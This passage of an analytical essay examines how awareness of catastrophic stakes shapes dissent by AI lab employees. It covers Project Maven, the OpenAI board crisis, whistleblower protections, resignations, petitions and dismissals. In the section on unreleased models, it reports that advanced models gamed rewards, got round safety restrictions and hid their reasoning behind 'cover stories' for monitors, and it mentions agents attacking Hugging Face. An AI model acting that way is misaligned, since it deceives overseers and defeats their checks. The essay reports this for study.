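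*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the mixed record. It combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrects for journals' preference for positive results. Licensing had an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. People may therefore take liberties because they have earned a good reputation, rather than because they have privately decided they are good. However, this comparison is between different experiments, so something else about the ones with observers could explain the difference. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence about private motives inconclusive.

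A lab's reputation for safety may deserve more attention than its employees' consciences, because outsiders who admire a company may question its next decision less closely, and its leaders may come to count on that. No experiment has tested this on companies.

Leaders of frontier labs can also fairly reply that they have unusual power over what happens, and that pretending otherwise would be worse. A leader who accepts this responsibility can still accept limits on it. His reaction when someone uses their authority to stop him should make it clearer whether he thinks of himself as a saviour.

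### When high stakes make people more careful

Awareness of high stakes can also improve judgement, so these charges don't mean that companies should talk about the stakes as little as possible. Pilots and nuclear engineers are expected to remember that their mistakes can kill. Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments in which researchers made wrong answers matter more, for example by telling participants that they would have to justify their judgements or that their answers would affect someone's life. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and in one study they were less overconfident. Time pressure made the same kinds of bias worse.

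In these experiments, the researchers made an error matter more "without increasing the attractiveness of any particular conclusion". A pilot checking the fuel is in roughly this position, since believing that a half-empty tank is full will not get the plane any further. A safety tester at an AI lab often does have a reason to prefer one answer. The tester hears that the model could be dangerous, which is a reason to get the answer right, but also that a delay could let a reckless rival win, which is a reason to hope that the model passes. On Kunda's account, talk of danger should make the test more careful, while talk of a race should bias it. Both can happen at once, because people can examine evidence thoroughly and still lean towards the answer they want.

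Having to justify a judgement helps only under certain conditions. Kunda notes that it reduced bias when people learned of the requirement before seeing the evidence, but not when they learned of it afterwards. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock added in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that it works best when people don't know what their audience thinks. People who do know tend to move towards the audience's opinion. Anthropic's staff know Amodei's opinions well, so reporting to him is a poor way to make their judgements more independent.

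Knowing that lives were at stake did not prevent the space shuttle Challenger disaster, which killed seven people in January 1986. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued for hours that the seals might fail in freezing weather. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

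Price concludes that people who give warnings need institutions to protect them, because others will resent the warnings and attack whoever gives them. He also thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who say that a potentially catastrophic risk can be ignored, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers. In organisations that handle dangerous work well, someone junior can often stop the work. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes aircraft carriers on which even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing.

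Aviation also makes it safe to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The system works partly because the large number of flights produces many small errors to learn from. AI labs can learn from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but they can't learn how to avoid extinction by studying repeated failures to avoid it.

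Nuclear weapons are a more worrying comparison because the stakes are closest to those the labs describe. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the American forces that the public had not known about. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, which he took for an intruder, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. Sagan argued that secrecy and loyalty to the organisation made it harder for the forces to learn from such events. Everyone involved understood how much harm a mistake could do, but many also had reasons to protect their unit's reputation.

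The American nuclear power industry improved after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They did so because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. Most of them were local monopolies at the time, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a competitor. An accident at one AI lab could similarly harm the others, but a lab that stops to fix something can lose customers within weeks.

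## Staff who use talk of the stakes to resist their employers

The zookeepers who felt most called to their work also expected the most of their zoos, and technology companies have seen the same pattern among their staff. A company that recruits people by describing its purpose also gives them a way to judge whether it has betrayed that purpose. An engineer who objects to a decision can then quote the company's own words, which managers find harder to dismiss than one employee's private morals.

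### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people and vehicles in drone footage using AI, and Google agreed to help. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract only in early 2018. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the total later reached about 4,000. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

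The signatories cited the motto "Don't be evil" as part of what set Google apart. They also anticipated the argument that somebody else would do the work, writing that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon didn't make the project any less risky for Google. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily help with both. Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned.

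On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms, though he said Google would still work with the armed forces in other areas. The protesters had got most of what they asked for. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

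### OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members and that OpenAI's structure existed to serve the mission of making AGI benefit all humanity. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

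According to the employees' letter, the directors told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees quoted this as proof that the directors were unfit. But the directors' statement follows naturally from OpenAI's charter, in which the company says its primary duty is to humanity. If a company might build something catastrophic, its mission could require it to close. The employees thought, also reasonably, that OpenAI could not make AGI safe if the company no longer existed.

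Both sides could quote the mission, so appealing to it couldn't settle the dispute. The directors also gave almost no examples of what Altman had done. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. That might have won over some employees if she had told them at the time. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

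Altman returned after five days. The employees had shown that they could overrule their board by threatening to leave together, provided they had somewhere to go. They used that power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had tried to restrain, so there is no reason to assume that powerful staff will always favour caution.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI said it had never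 taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on June 4 called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

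OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is much less useful to someone who thinks the company's leaders are the problem than to someone reporting a careless manager. Altman also sat on the safety committee. That summer a group of senators asked OpenAI who its whistleblower channels reported to, in a letter on Senator Schatz's website.

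Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, credited the company with changing its exit agreements. But he warned that employees "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as being fired and sued, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring, officially for leaking information. He said the company had told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had shared with the board about OpenAI's poor security.

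### Sharma's resignation and the petition

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, and was thinking of studying poetry. Landymore reports in *Doom and Gloom* that he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Sharma wrote in a letter to colleagues that the world was "in peril", and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, in himself and in the organisation, to let values govern actions.

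Landymore found Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". It is consistent with a serious dispute inside Anthropic or with exhaustion, so readers can supply their own reasons for a respected insider's departure. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, treats it as a sign that governments were pushing AI companies to put military needs above safety. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but Sharma did not blame that dispute for his resignation.

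A much larger group of employees spoke up on July 28 in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 on August 2. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that industry, governments and society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

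The petition uses the race between companies to argue for restraint, since the harder it is for any company to stop alone, the more all of them need an agreement. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, put this more bluntly in a comment beneath the petition, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that people had to coordinate to slow down.

It is debatable whether this was resistance. The signatories asked nothing of their employers and did not call for an immediate pause. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The petition may require little of the chief executives who sign it, because everyone can carry on working until the government acts.

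It could still have been useful. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. If labs race mainly because each expects the others to race, it matters that people at rival labs have publicly said they want a way to slow down. Employees can also remind Amodei of what he signed.

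### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. His post on X got over 150 million views within two days. He wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, but he didn't accuse them of faking their concern. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thinks the safety work is inadequate given the pressure it operates under.

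Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway. The charge against Anthropic is worse in one way, since ignorance partly excuses the people at OpenAI. He could make that charge only because Anthropic's staff talk about the danger so much.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues, who stayed at the company, endorsed much of what he had written. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior who had misunderstood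 the company.

In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon says he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Since he was making a prediction rather than reporting misconduct, "whistleblower" is slightly misleading. His prediction is plausible, given the shortened tests at OpenAI, but he had only four months at Anthropic to see how it behaves.

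Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do. Coxon did ask lab researchers to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Politicians also made use of him. New York's city council invited him to speak at a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. That seems to give the post too much credit, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

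### Fears about unreleased models

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that, by November, many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

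The employees gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and a more capable model gets better at earning them by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

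Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it isn't enough to establish how many employees hold these views, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The sources disagreed about what should happen next. One option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point because a lab could use a model it considers too dangerous for customers to speed up its own research, as the petitioners feared. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even at a cost, and mentioned a delay in pretraining. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

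Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The executives had been warning the public about those risks for years, so the complaint was that they no longer acted as if they believed their own warnings.

### Why the companies listen

A lab can't easily replace its best researchers. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. More people know how now, but pay has also risen. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars during the 2025 hiring contest. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Competition usually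 pushes labs to hurry, but here it helps employees who want caution, because a rival will gladly hire them.

Researchers also have an audience. Labs let them post on X about their successes and their rivals' failings, which helps with recruitment. That makes it awkward for a lab to stop them from posting when they start criticising it.

Curi found signs that pressure from staff had changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised in public. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

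The employees may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the pace of the company's technological progress drove its positions. Other sources said executives were adapting to a political backlash and had decided to shape rules they could no longer prevent. These pressures all grew at about the same time. Brockman's donation is probably the clearest case of staff influence, because it was one man's decision and his colleagues had objected to it.

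Some people in Washington dislike the arrangement. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Curi thinks any deal between the labs, or with a government, would now have to satisfy their top scientists. That could make a pacing agreement harder to negotiate, but might also make it harder to break. OpenAI's engineers can see what is running in its data centres, which a rival can't, and an engineer who had signed the petition might report a secret training run. That would depend on the engineer being able to speak without losing their job.

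### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

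The three published a four-page letter a week later. Forlini (2026) reports their accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

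Balesni worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also denied leaking concerns to The Information about monitoring the Astra model. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

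OpenAI denied this. KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* reports the company's statement that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details. A company in its position has secrets worth protecting, including some that would help an attacker, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. Korbak and Wang gave more specific explanations, but they were also defending their reputations.

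Outsiders and most of OpenAI's staff can't tell who is right. The dismissals could therefore discourage people from speaking even if they were fully justified, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Their safest course is to say less to outside auditors.

### What holds people back

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. The company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion, so Coxon probably gave up a lot of money. Few people would do the same, and someone with children and a San Francisco mortgage has a stronger reason to wait two months. But once employees own their shares outright and can sell them, the money makes it easier to risk annoying their employer. Now that Anthropic has gone public, more of its staff may be in that position.

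Secrecy weakens the warnings even of staff who speak out. "Right to Warn" could not disclose the information that worried its signatories, Mills's sources were anonymous, and Coxon mostly described beliefs and pressures. The public learns how frightened insiders are but little about what frightened them, and those fears could be mistaken.

Many who share these fears stay because they think a less careful person would take their place. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that if those who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. A lab whose most worried researchers resign might become more reckless. Hirschman also saw that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave, so a researcher who has decided never to resign has given up much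 of their influence. The Brookings commentary adds that even scarce researchers can't stop a release alone, because executives control the enormous budgets for training.

Coxon and Hubinger may have been more effective together than alone. Coxon's sacrifice drew attention, and Hubinger could confirm what Anthropic's staff believed because he still worked there. Shaya Zarkesh, who also resigned from Anthropic, went further and questioned whether the company should exist.

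### Whether the alarm helps the companies

Sceptics suspect that these warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. The timing of Coxon's post is consistent with this suspicion, as both companies were preparing to sell shares, and on the same day OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and a new model more powerful than Astra.

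The case that Coxon was secretly promoting anyone is very weak. He anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a passage that CTech quotes. He later pointed out that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but calling the company irresponsible is unlikely to increase their value.

Alarm can benefit a company even when the person raising it is sincere. Investors may take it mainly as evidence that the technology works. Anthropic also looks honest when its own scientists admit in public that they have no plan for superintelligence, and this may attract more of the careful people it wants to hire. Cal Newport read the same admission very differently, titling his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If enough customers and lawmakers agree with him, the admission will hurt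 the company.

Open dissent may also help people to keep working, as jokes about the slogans may have done for Kunda's engineers at Tech. A researcher who signs a petition, argues on Slack and posts that AI might kill everyone may then go back to improving the company's model with an easier mind. This can suit managers even if they didn't plan it. The dissent can still be sincere, but the amount of it is a poor measure of its effect.

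A better measure is how much the company stands to lose. OpenAI lost nothing by endorsing a petition to the government, but it could lose something by supporting an audit bill or giving METR access to its systems. Whichever side is right about the dismissals, OpenAI was willing to look as though it was punishing safety researchers, which also counts against the idea that companies welcome all alarm as free publicity.

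### The labs' staff and Google's staff compared

Google had more than 80,000 employees in 2018, and about one in twenty signed the Maven letter. Most of the signers were easier to replace than a leading AI researcher is today. They won because they asked for something small and clear. Google could drop the contract on its own, Maven was worth a tiny fraction of its revenue, and everybody would know whether it had complied.

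Lab employees have more power individually but are asking for much more. Slowing the development of better models would affect the labs' main business, and most dissenters accept that a company can achieve little by slowing down alone. So far, the changes that Curi credits partly to staff pressure have concerned donations, lobbying and relations with the government, which are about as central to an AI lab as Maven was to Google. Anthropic has delayed pretraining a model, but Amodei has not said that pressure from employees was the reason.

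Google's staff also saw the company withdraw a concession they had won. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the revision in a blog post that referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The state bills that OpenAI's researchers say they helped the company to support could last longer, because a company can't repeal a law.
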